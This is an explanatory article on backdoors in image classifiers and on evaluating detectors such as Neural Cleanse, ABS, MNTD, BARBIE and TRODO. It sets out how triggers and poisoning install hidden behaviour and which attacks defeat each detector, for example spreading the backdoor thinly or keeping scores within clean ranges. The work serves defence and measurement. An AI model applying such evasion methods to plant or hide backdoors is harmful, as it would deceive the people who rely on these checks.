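# Evaluating backdoor detectors for neural networks: attack coverage, class balance and worst-case performance

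## What a backdoor is and what a detector must decide

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or change chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list of classes. A backdoor detector is a procedure for telling backdoored networks from clean ones or, in other versions of the task, for identifying images that carry a trigger.

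In the best-known example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained networks to find U.S. road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The training data included extra copies of stop-sign photographs, labelled as speed-limit signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note added at the bottom of the sign. Each of three networks was trained with a different sticker, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the stickered photographs. When the researchers put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95%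 confidence.

A customer who downloads such a network, or pays someone else to train it, would normally check its accuracy on held-out images. None of those images has a sticker on it, so the network passes. The network trained to respond to the bomb sticker did recognise fewer ordinary speed-limit signs than the network without a backdoor (76.3% against 88.3%), but most of that loss doesn't show in the overall average, and the customer has no clean copy to compare with.

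Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an ordinary network gets them wrong. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes two differences. The alteration in an adversarial example works only on that image, while a trigger works on arbitrary images, and a trigger does nothing until the attacker has changed the network. Some later attacks blur the first difference by giving every image its own trigger, but the second still holds.

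### Poisoning the training data

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists three ways to install a backdoor: tampering with the training data, with the training code, or directly with the network's weights. Tampering with the data is the usual method and is called poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the surveyed papers, but much lower rates can be enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) put about 50 poisoned images into a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, a rate of less than 0.01%, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time.

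That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies as the attacker intended. The label that the attacker wants those inputs to receive is the target class. For an attack with a single target class t, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the rate as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where x is a test image, y is its true class, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and f is the network. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. If they stayed in, then on a dataset with ten equally common classes a trigger with no effect at all would score about 10%. The ASR describes the strength of the attack and gives no direct indication of how easily a detector would find it.

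In the road-sign attack, the poisoned images had wrong labels, since a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. This is dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks at the images can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that finding some of them takes little effort. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

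In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels alone. This alone rarely works, because a network can already recognise a bird from its shape and plumage and so has little reason to learn the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, Turner and colleagues got an ASR above 50% for only one choice of class. They then made the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small adversarial perturbation, so that the trigger became easier to learn than the image's own features. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower ASR. The size of the target class also caps the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,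 poisoning every image in one class poisons only 1% of the data, as Abad and colleagues note.

### Label mappings

The label mapping defines which source classes the trigger affects and the target class for each. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a mapping as a set of (source, target) pairs in which no source class appears twice. Most experiments use one of three mappings. In the table, K is the number of classes, which are numbered from 0.

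| Label mapping | Effect of the trigger | Pairs in a ten-class dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Every other class goes to one target class | 9 |
| One-to-one | One source class goes to one target class; the rest stay put | 1 |
| All-to-all | Every class y goes to another class, typically (y + 1) mod K | 10 |

The stop-sign attack was one-to-one. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that most published work studies all-to-one attacks, partly because a mapping with many targets is harder for a network to learn. With 0.2% of a ten-class training set poisoned, they measured an ASR of 87.8% for one target class, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. An all-to-all network in a detector's test may therefore carry a weaker backdoor than an all-to-one network with the same poisoning rate, so a reader needs the ASR of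 both before blaming the detector for a miss. However, Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all backdoor on handwritten digits that gave more than 99% of triggered images the intended wrong label.

### Trigger families

A patch trigger replaces a small, fixed region of the image with a set pattern, as the stickers did. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the operation as x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where p is the pattern, the mask m marks where it goes, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

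A blended trigger mixes a second image faintly into the first. The same formula describes it, but the mask has a small constant value over the whole picture instead of the value 1 in one corner. Chen and colleagues introduced blended triggers and also tried physical ones, such as a particular pair of reading glasses that makes a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else.

Warping triggers distort an image instead of adding content to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) shift the image's pixels along a small, smooth, fixed distortion field, which people find hard to notice. In their inspection test, warped images fooled human judges 38.6% of the time, against 8.7% for patches. Networks trained on warped images in the ordinary way tended to learn stray pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with randomly disturbed warps and correct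 labels. To do this, the attacker must control the training process, not just some of the data.

In attacks with input-specific triggers, a second network generates a different pattern for each image, and each pattern is meant to work only on that image. Nguyen and Tran's 2020 version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.3% on CIFAR-10, but when they put each image's trigger on a different image, the network still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time. A defender who recovers one of these triggers therefore learns little about the others.

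### Three levels of detection

Detection methods fall into three groups, which differ in what the detector classifies. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) calls them model-level, input-level and dataset-level.

| Level | Item classified | What the defender usually has | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A whole trained network | The network and a small set of clean images, but no triggered ones | A sound network goes to waste | A backdoored network goes into service |
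| Input | One image sent to a working network | The network and the incoming images, triggered ones included | The system rejects an ordinary image | The attacker's image gets through |
| Dataset | One training image | The training set, and often control of training | A good training image goes to waste | A poisoned image stays in the training set |

Defenders can have very different access to other networks even within model-level detection. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean networks for comparison, because anyone who had one could simply use it. Mazeika and colleagues ran a public competition in which entrants could train their detectors on a large collection of networks already labelled as clean or backdoored.

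Scores from different levels cannot be compared. A dataset-level detector that finds 95% of poisoned images is not necessarily better than a model-level detector that finds 90% of backdoored networks. Suppose that an attacker poisons 5% of a training set of 50,000 images, and the dataset-level detector finds 95% of those 2,500 images. The 125 it misses make up about 0.26% of the remaining data if it has removed nothing else. Wang, Tian and colleagues measured an ASR of 87.8% with 0.2% of the data poisoned, so the detector could leave the whole backdoor in place. An input-level score measures something else again, because it usually summarizes thousands of decisions about images sent to the same few networks. What follows is mainly about model-level detection.

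### The image datasets

Researchers build the clean and backdoored networks for these tests from a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | about 39,000 | varies, often resized to 32 × 32 |
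| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | over 1 million | varies |

Most defences are tested on small datasets. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their survey had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K. Training effort is a likely reason, since every item in a model-level test is a network that somebody has to train. Dataset size affects the results. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of published defences themselves, several that had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-100 either left the backdoor active on ImageNet-1K or ruined the network's ordinary accuracy. Those experiments mostly measured how well defences suppressed backdoors, not how well they detected them, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. Still, a detector that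 looks for the target class has ten candidates to examine on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet-1K, so a good score on CIFAR-10 does not establish much about performance on ImageNet-1K.

### Counting a detector's errors

A model-level detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The invented counts below illustrate these outcomes for a test set of 200 networks, 50 of which have a backdoor.

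| | Detector flags the network | Detector passes the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives | 50 |
| Clean | 15 false positives | 135 true negatives | 150 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored items that the detector flags, here 45/50, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags, here 15/150, or 10%. Each rate uses only one row of the table. Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each network and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so a TPR reported without the FPR is close to meaningless. Published results often replace the table with one number, such as accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) or AUROC (the chance that a backdoored network gets a higher score than a clean one).

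To interpret such a number, a reader first needs to know what proportion of the tested networks are clean. Accuracy and the share of alarms that are false depend on that proportion, but the TPR and FPR do not.

The TPR also depends on which attacks the testers choose. Suppose that 45 of the 50 backdoored networks in the table have patch triggers and five have warping triggers. A detector that catches every patch trigger and no warping triggers gets the TPR of 90% shown above. It would get 100% if the testers had left warping out.

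The detection rate also depends on how the testers combine the verdicts on the 50 backdoored networks. Pooling them all gives 90%, giving the two attacks equal weight gives 50%, and reporting the lower of the two attacks' rates gives zero.

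## How detectors work and what each assumes about the attack

A model-level detector has to find a backdoor without seeing its trigger, so it looks for a side effect of backdoor training. Different methods look for different side effects. A detector misses attacks that don't produce the side effect it looks for, and it raises false alarms on clean networks that happen to show it.

### Trigger inversion with Neural Cleanse

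Neural Cleanse treats a trigger as a shortcut. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, it takes a large change to turn every picture of a cat, ship or truck into something that the network classifies as a bird. If the network has a backdoor with "bird" as its target class, a small patch is enough. Wang and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest change that moves images from all other classes into class i. For a trigger T with target class t,

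δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i

The first part holds because the trigger is itself a change that works. The second part assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger, which is likely if the trigger has to escape notice, and that the other classes are hard to reach.

The detector estimates δᵢ for each class in turn. It searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ, and changes each clean image x to

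x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

This is the patch formula from the previous section, and the search can give the mask any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. For class i, the search minimises

ℓ(i, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the network, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when f confidently puts x′ in class i, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a trigger that works and a trigger that is small. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class i.

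A network with K classes gives K mask sizes. To decide whether one of them is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). It takes the median of the mask sizes, works out how far each size is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the mask sizes are normally distributed, the constant makes the denominator an estimate of their standard deviation, so an index of 2 means a size about two standard deviations from the median. Medians work well here because one extreme value hardly changes them, but it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. If a class has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, Neural Cleanse reports it as a target class and the network as backdoored.

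Suppose that a ten-class network for 32 × 32 images gives the following mask sizes, which are invented.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 92 | 105 | 88 | 14 | 110 | 97 | 101 | 84 | 95 | 126 |
| Distance from the median | 4 | 9 | 8 | 82 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

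The median size is 96 and the median distance is 8.5, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 8.5, or about 12.6. Class 3 has an index of 82/12.6 = 6.5, and the detector flags it. Class 9 also has an index above 2, but its mask is unusually large, so the detector doesn't flag it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on a clean version of each. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. Four of the backdoors used a white square covering about 1% of the image, with poisoning rates of 10% to 20%, and the other two used triggers covering 7%. The test was small, and all its triggers were of the kind the method was designed to detect.

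The search is slow because it runs once for each class. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it took about 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison.

### Attacks that defeat the mask comparison

A large trigger needs a large mask, which may be no smaller than the masks of the clean classes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic-sign images, the index fell below the threshold once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the face network with 1,283 classes. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because clean classes need larger masks in a network with more classes.

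Blended triggers should cause the same difficulty even though they are faint. Mixing a second image into all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image at 10% strength gives a mask size of about 102, in the middle of the clean sizes in the example. Warping and input-specific triggers fit the formula even less well, because they change each image differently, so no fixed pattern Δ reproduces them.

Several target classes in one network cause a different problem. Suppose the ten-class network has five target classes with mask sizes of 12, 14, 15, 17 and 18, and five clean classes with sizes of 95, 97, 101, 105 and 110. The median is 56.5, in the gap between the two groups, and every class is about equally far from it, so the smallest mask gets an index of only 0.7. In an all-to-all attack, all ten masks would be small and none would stand out. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three target classes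 out of ten on digits, but on traffic signs detection became very difficult with more than eight out of 43. The searches still recovered the triggers in those networks and only the comparison between classes failed, so a person who looked at the recovered patterns could still have become suspicious.

The search also misses one-to-one backdoors. It uses images from every class, but the trigger affects only one of them, so no small change works on all the images. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches instead of 10 on a ten-class dataset and 1,806 instead of 43 on GTSRB. They tried this on one digit-recognition network and found the backdoor, but left a fuller evaluation to later work.

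### Failures with two classes and with deep networks

The attacks above all violate the assumptions of Neural Cleanse. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) looked for failures where those assumptions hold. They reran the published code on all-to-one backdoors with a small fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image.

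Their first result proves that the method cannot work on a network with two classes. Let the two mask sizes be a < b. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The index is then 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the values of a and b. Since the threshold is 2, Neural Cleanse labels every two-class network clean. The index is 0.7 in the example with five target classes for the same reason, since half of the masks are small and half are large.

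The second result comes from experiments on four large architectures with between 19 and 152 layers. Qiu and colleagues trained eight pairs of networks, one clean and one backdoored for each architecture on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. All the backdoors had an ASR above 99%. Neural Cleanse classified both networks correctly in only one pair, the 19-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both networks in two pairs and passed both in the other five. It therefore got nine of 16 verdicts right, while a detector that always gave the same answer would get eight.

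The patterns the search recovered from the deeper networks looked more like features of the target class than like the trigger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover. The experiment can't isolate depth as the cause, because it had one pair for each combination and the 19-layer network also failed on GTSRB. It does show that success on small networks is weak evidence of success on large ones. Even so, Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

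### Neuron stimulation with ABS

Another of those three, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), starts with individual neurons. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, ABS runs a clean image through the network and varies the activation of one neuron, holding the others in its layer fixed, to see how the outputs change. It flags the neuron if some range of its activation strongly raises the score of one class. ABS keeps about ten flagged neurons and, for each, searches for an image pattern that would activate it. Finally, it adds each pattern to other clean images. If a pattern makes the network assign more than 88% of them to the same class, ABS reports a backdoor.

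Detectors that stimulate individual neurons assume that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor. A network could spread the same behaviour over hundreds of neurons, and stimulating any one of them would have little effect.

Qiu and colleagues found that ABS scores depend heavily on the poisoning rate. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 50%, 11% and 1.5% of the training images poisoned. The attack success rate was over 99% even at the lower rates, but at 11% and 1.5% the ABS scores were below the threshold and close to those of clean networks. This is probably because heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it out. Most published attacks use rates below 11%. The original ABS paper listed poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, but according to Qiu and colleagues it gave a single score without saying which rate it was for.

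They also built an attack that deliberately spreads the backdoor through the network, by training it into a clean network without letting any weight change by more than 0.01. Even with half the training images poisoned, ABS could not distinguish the backdoored network from the original. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the best pattern ABS recovered worked on 21.8% of images for the backdoored network and 21.2% for the clean one, although the real trigger worked on 99.8%.

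ABS did better in other tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own detector in *BARBIE*, and ABS flagged over 96% of networks with all-to-one patch backdoors on three datasets, though only about 20% on MNIST. They had first reset its threshold using labelled clean and backdoored networks, because the published threshold worked very badly in their experiments. Resetting the threshold would not have helped in the tests by Qiu and colleagues, where clean and backdoored networks had nearly the same scores.

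Researchers have also adapted trigger inversion to other kinds of trigger. Some versions search for image filters instead of patches, and others search the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the U.S. government research programme TrojAI, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. TopoTrigger, one of the programme's methods, favours patterns that form a single connected patch. It generates several candidates for each network and passes measurements of them to a classifier trained on labelled networks to recognise real triggers. In tests, its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

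### Detectors trained on example networks

Other detectors learn the whole decision from examples instead of searching for a trigger. *Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, feeds a fixed set of artificial images to each network and classifies the network by its outputs. With ten images and ten classes, each network produces 100 numbers, which a simple classifier turns into a probability that the network has a backdoor.

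The artificial images, called litmus patterns, start as arbitrary pixels, and training adjusts them together with the classifier. For example networks f₁ to f_N and patterns z₁ to z_M, the training minimises

Σₙ L( h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

where h is the classifier, cₙ is 1 if network n has a backdoor and 0 if not, L is the classification loss, and R discourages noisy patterns. Once training is over, a new network needs only one pass for each pattern, so the check takes very little time.

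This kind of detector needs both clean and backdoored examples because of the label cₙ. Neural Cleanse can compare the classes within one network, using the clean classes as a reference, but a list of 100 outputs has no such reference. Clean networks differ from one another because of their random starting weights, and nobody knows beforehand which differences indicate a backdoor. The detector has to learn this from the backdoored examples, and it needs the clean ones to learn the range of ordinary variation.

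Producing the example networks takes a lot of computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each of four datasets, half of them with a backdoor. They made 20 small patch triggers and used ten in the training networks and the other ten in the test networks. The detector's AUROC was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on GTSRB and 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST, even random noise images worked well as probes, which suggests that those backdoors changed the networks' outputs quite broadly. The noise images became much less effective when the attacker used few poisoned images, while the trained probes kept working.

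The test triggers were new to the detector, but they were patches of the same size as the training triggers. The classifier was not trained on networks that had learned a warping trigger. Such networks may respond similarly to the patterns, but the method gives no reason to expect this.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) takes a similar approach with a wider range of examples. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), the defender trains a large set of "shadow" networks, then trains a classifier on their outputs while optimising the probe images at the same time. Each backdoored shadow network gets a randomly drawn attack, with either a patch or a blended trigger. The paper also includes a baseline trained only on clean networks. Such a detector can detect that a network is unusual, but its training data doesn't show which unusual features come from backdoors.

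Training thousands of shadow networks takes so long that the published MNTD code stops early and uses only a small part of the data. In the reproduction by Qiu and colleagues, training 4,096 CIFAR-10 shadow networks still took 14 hours, and the networks classified only about 39% of ordinary images correctly. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean test networks for eight passes through the data instead of four, the AUROC for patch backdoors fell from 96% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

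Qiu and colleagues tested MNTD on 40 fully trained networks with a different architecture, half of them backdoored. The AUROC was 43%. When the clean networks had trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, it was 13%, which means the detector usually gave the clean network the higher suspicion score. They conclude that the classifier had largely learned to recognise well-trained networks. This confusion was possible because the backdoored shadow networks had learned their triggers thoroughly, while all the shadow networks had learned the ordinary task poorly.

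MNTD needs example networks that resemble the suspect network in everything except the backdoor. If the clean and backdoored examples also differ in some other way, its classifier may learn that difference instead. Qiu and colleagues point out that a defender who can train thousands of close matches could probably train one clean network and use that. MNTD makes more sense for an organisation that screens many similar networks.

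### Classifiers that read the weights

A detector can also use the network's weights instead of its outputs. The teams in the TrojAI programme calculated summary statistics for each layer, including the minimum, maximum, mean and norm of the weights and the singular values of the weight matrices. They used these statistics to train standard classifiers, such as random forests, on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. Once the classifier is trained, screening is fast because no image has to pass through the suspect network.

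Another TrojAI team trained a logistic regression on the weights themselves to separate clean from backdoored networks. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 in a round of image classifiers that had started from public pre-trained networks. Networks that start from the same weights stay roughly aligned, so each weight has a similar role in all of them, and the detector can subtract the common starting point.

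Networks trained from random starting weights have no such alignment. Two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their hidden neurons in a different order, and a classifier that compares weights position by position cannot recognize that they are equivalent. Reese and colleagues report that, on networks from the public competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran, sorting the weights within each layer raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST and from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Sorting hurt detection on the networks with a common starting point, lowering the AUROC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80, because it discards the informative positions.

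Weight classifiers assume that backdoors leave similar patterns in the weights of the example networks and the suspect network. These patterns should be weakest in a large network trained on an easy task, because many of its weights barely affect performance on the task and the backdoor can spread across them. A backdoor should also be hard to detect if the attacker keeps every weight close to its value in a clean network, as Qiu and colleagues did against ABS, unless the defender has that clean network for comparison.

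One weight-based test needs no labelled networks, though they can improve its threshold. In many networks the last layer has a row of weights for each class and receives only non-negative inputs. A backdoored network has to assign triggered images of every kind to the target class, as well as that class's own images, so the target's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. The test adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. Like the mask comparison in Neural Cleanse, it is weak against all-to-all backdoors, which make every class a target class, so no single total may stand out.

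### Internal representations with BARBIE

Zhang and colleagues' detector, BARBIE, analyses the network's internal representations, which are the activations in a middle layer that summarise an image before later layers classify it. BARBIE mixes the representations of two classes and measures how strongly each influences the result.

Let v_b and v_k be representations that the network assigns to classes b and k, and let g be the part of the network after the middle layer. The relative competition score is the smallest mixing proportion β for which

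g( (1 − β)v_b + βv_k ) = k

If β is 0.7, the mixture has to be 70% class k before the network changes its prediction to k, so class b is dominant. If β is 0.2, only 20% class k is enough to change the prediction. A ten-class network has one score for each of its 90 ordered pairs of classes.

A backdoor can raise or lower a class's average score. Zhang and colleagues compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with backdoored ones. Where the trigger worked on every source class, they used triggered images to represent the target class. In the clean network, the classes they examined averaged 0.44 and 0.52. An all-to-one patch backdoor gave its target class an average of 0.65, since a universal trigger overrides whatever else is in the image. Input-specific triggers gave an average of 0.17, since each works only in its own image and loses its influence when mixed with anything else. For a backdoor with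 one source class, that class had an unusually low average of 0.32.

A real defender has no triggered images, so BARBIE constructs representations by gradient descent. For each class, it finds one representation that the later layers assign to that class as confidently as possible, and a second that also suppresses the scores of all other classes. The second is meant to reveal whatever the backdoor has added to the target class. BARBIE computes the competition scores between the two sets, then derives averages, differences and measures of spread. It compares all of these with slightly widened ranges from known clean networks and flags a network that falls outside them.

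BARBIE treats both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious, so it doesn't depend on a small trigger or a single target class. It needs clean networks to set its ranges, but no images or backdoored networks. In the experiments, 60 clean networks were available for each dataset, with the same architecture and training data as the suspect networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model-sharing platform could obtain clean networks from trusted sources.

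BARBIE also requires choosing how far to widen the ranges. Widening them too little produces false alarms, and widening them too much lets backdoored networks through. Zhang and colleagues used a different setting for each dataset. A defender with only clean networks could measure how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a backdoor.

The attack most likely to defeat BARBIE would train the network to keep its competition scores within the clean ranges. Zhang and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks and report that BARBIE still caught nearly all the resulting networks. A researcher more interested in breaking the method might find a better attack.

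### Output confidence with TRODO

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRODO, a detector that measures how easily a network becomes confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Ideally, a ten-class classifier would give such an image a probability of about 0.1 for each class. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that backdoor training distorts the boundaries between classes and creates "blind spots", regions where the network is confident about images unlike anything in its clean training data.

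The detector starts with a set of unfamiliar images. If the defender has some clean training images, TRODO distorts them so heavily that they no longer show a recognisable object. Otherwise it distorts images from Tiny ImageNet. It then adds a small adversarial change to each image, chosen to raise the network's highest class probability. The suspicion score is the average rise:

S = average of [ confidence after the change − confidence before ]

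TRODO limits the size of the change using a surrogate, a clean network that the defender has. It finds the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence to 0.5, then applies the same limit to the suspect. The score is the rise in confidence. For example, a surrogate that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 would score 0.4, and a suspect that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 under the same limit would score 0.8. TRODO sets its threshold from the spread of the surrogate's scores on individual images, so it needs no backdoored examples.

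TRODO's score uses the highest probability, whichever class that is, so in principle the label mapping doesn't matter. The trigger's shape shouldn't matter much either, because TRODO doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues also expect the method to work on networks that the attacker has trained to resist adversarial changes, since that training protects familiar images much better than unfamiliar ones.

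TRODO assumes that the surrogate is a fair comparison. A clean suspect will look backdoored if its architecture or training makes it gain confidence more easily than the surrogate. Images close to the training data reveal the blind spots better than distant ones, and TRODO's average accuracy was 90.7% with clean training images and 79.4% without them. An attacker could try to remove the blind spots by training the backdoored network to stay uncertain about unfamiliar images, including adversarially altered ones.

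### Detecting triggered inputs and poisoned training images

STRIP is an input-level method that perturbs each incoming image, such as by overlaying other images, and measures how much the network's predictions vary. Predictions vary for an ordinary image, while a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. Zhang and colleagues note that STRIP works less well for input-specific triggers and for triggers limited to certain source classes, because both are less strongly linked to the target class. Activation clustering is a dataset-level method that groups training images by their internal activations. Kolouri and colleagues explain that a genuine image of the target class activates features of that class, while a poisoned image activates features of its original class plus the trigger, so the two tend to form separate clusters. An attacker can defeat this method by training the network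 to produce similar activations for both kinds of image.

### Expected weaknesses

The last column of the table gives predictions based on how each method works, and experiments can contradict them. For example, a trigger covering 7% of the image should need a fairly large mask. But in one of the face-recognition networks that Wang and colleagues tested, Neural Cleanse found a pattern less than a tenth of the trigger's size that activated the same backdoor.

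| Method | Signal | Main assumption | Attack expected to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One class with an unusually small mask | A small, fixed trigger works on all source classes, and few classes are targets | Large, blended, warping or input-specific triggers; one-to-one and all-to-all mappings |
| ABS | A neuron that strongly raises the score of one class | One or a few neurons carry the backdoor | Low poisoning rates; limits on how far each weight can move |
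| Universal Litmus Patterns | Outputs on trained probe images | The backdoor affects outputs as it did in the example networks | Trigger types missing from the examples |
| MNTD | Outputs on trained probe images | Suspect and example networks had similar training and similar attacks | Trigger types missing from the examples; networks with different training |
| Weight statistics | Distribution and structure of the weights | Backdoors leave a similar mark on the weights of similar networks | Backdoors spread thinly over a large network; weights kept close to clean values |
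| BARBIE | Competition between the internal representations of classes | Clean networks stay within a known range of scores | Training that keeps the scores within that range |
| TRODO | Rise in confidence on altered unfamiliar images | Backdoor training creates blind spots that a clean surrogate lacks | Training that keeps confidence low on such images |
| STRIP (input level) | Stable answers when the image changes | The trigger still works after the change | Input-specific triggers; triggers limited to certain source classes |
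| Activation clustering (dataset level) | Separate clusters of activations | Poisoned and genuine images activate different features | Training that makes their activations similar |

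## How test sets of clean and backdoored models are built

Every item in a model-level test is a whole trained network, so test sets take a lot of computing time to build. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI even the simpler networks, such as image classifiers, took 5 to 10 hours each on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a test set of 288 image classifiers takes 1,440 to 2,880 processor-hours, not counting the networks that detectors learn from. Academic test sets are often much smaller. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used ten backdoored networks for each attack and setting, and the original test of Neural Cleanse used six in total.

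### Training, checking and splitting

Building a test set usually takes five steps:

1. Train the clean networks, each from a different random seed, so that their starting weights differ.
2. For each attack, poison the training data and train a group of backdoored networks, varying the seed and often the trigger and target class.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate (ASR) of each backdoored network.
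4. Discard the networks that fall short on either measure.
5. Split the rest into one set for building and tuning detectors and another for testing them.

A test set is easier for detectors that analyze weights when all its networks were trained from the same public model. TrojAI staff therefore trained networks from random starting weights whenever feasible.

For the early image rounds, the staff pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later they also used colour filters, called Instagram triggers, that change the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one source class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the staff also put the trigger on images that didn't meet the condition and left their labels correct. One network could contain up to four triggers.

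The accuracy check matters for clean networks too, because a badly trained one may consistently confuse two classes, which looks much like a backdoor to a detector. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, and the staff tried to limit them by training accurate networks that also resisted adversarial examples. Some well-trained clean networks still have weaknesses, known as natural trojans, that resemble backdoors.

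The clean and backdoored groups should also match in architecture, accuracy and length of training, to avoid the confounding that affected Meta Neural Trojan Detection.

### The effect of discarding weak backdoors

Some attacks fail to install a backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues found that four of their eight attacks, including the BadNets patch and the WaNet warp, did not reliably work on the EfficientNet-B3 architecture, although the same training scheme easily put backdoors into another network. Counting a failed attack as a missed detection would penalise the detector for not finding a backdoor that doesn't exist.

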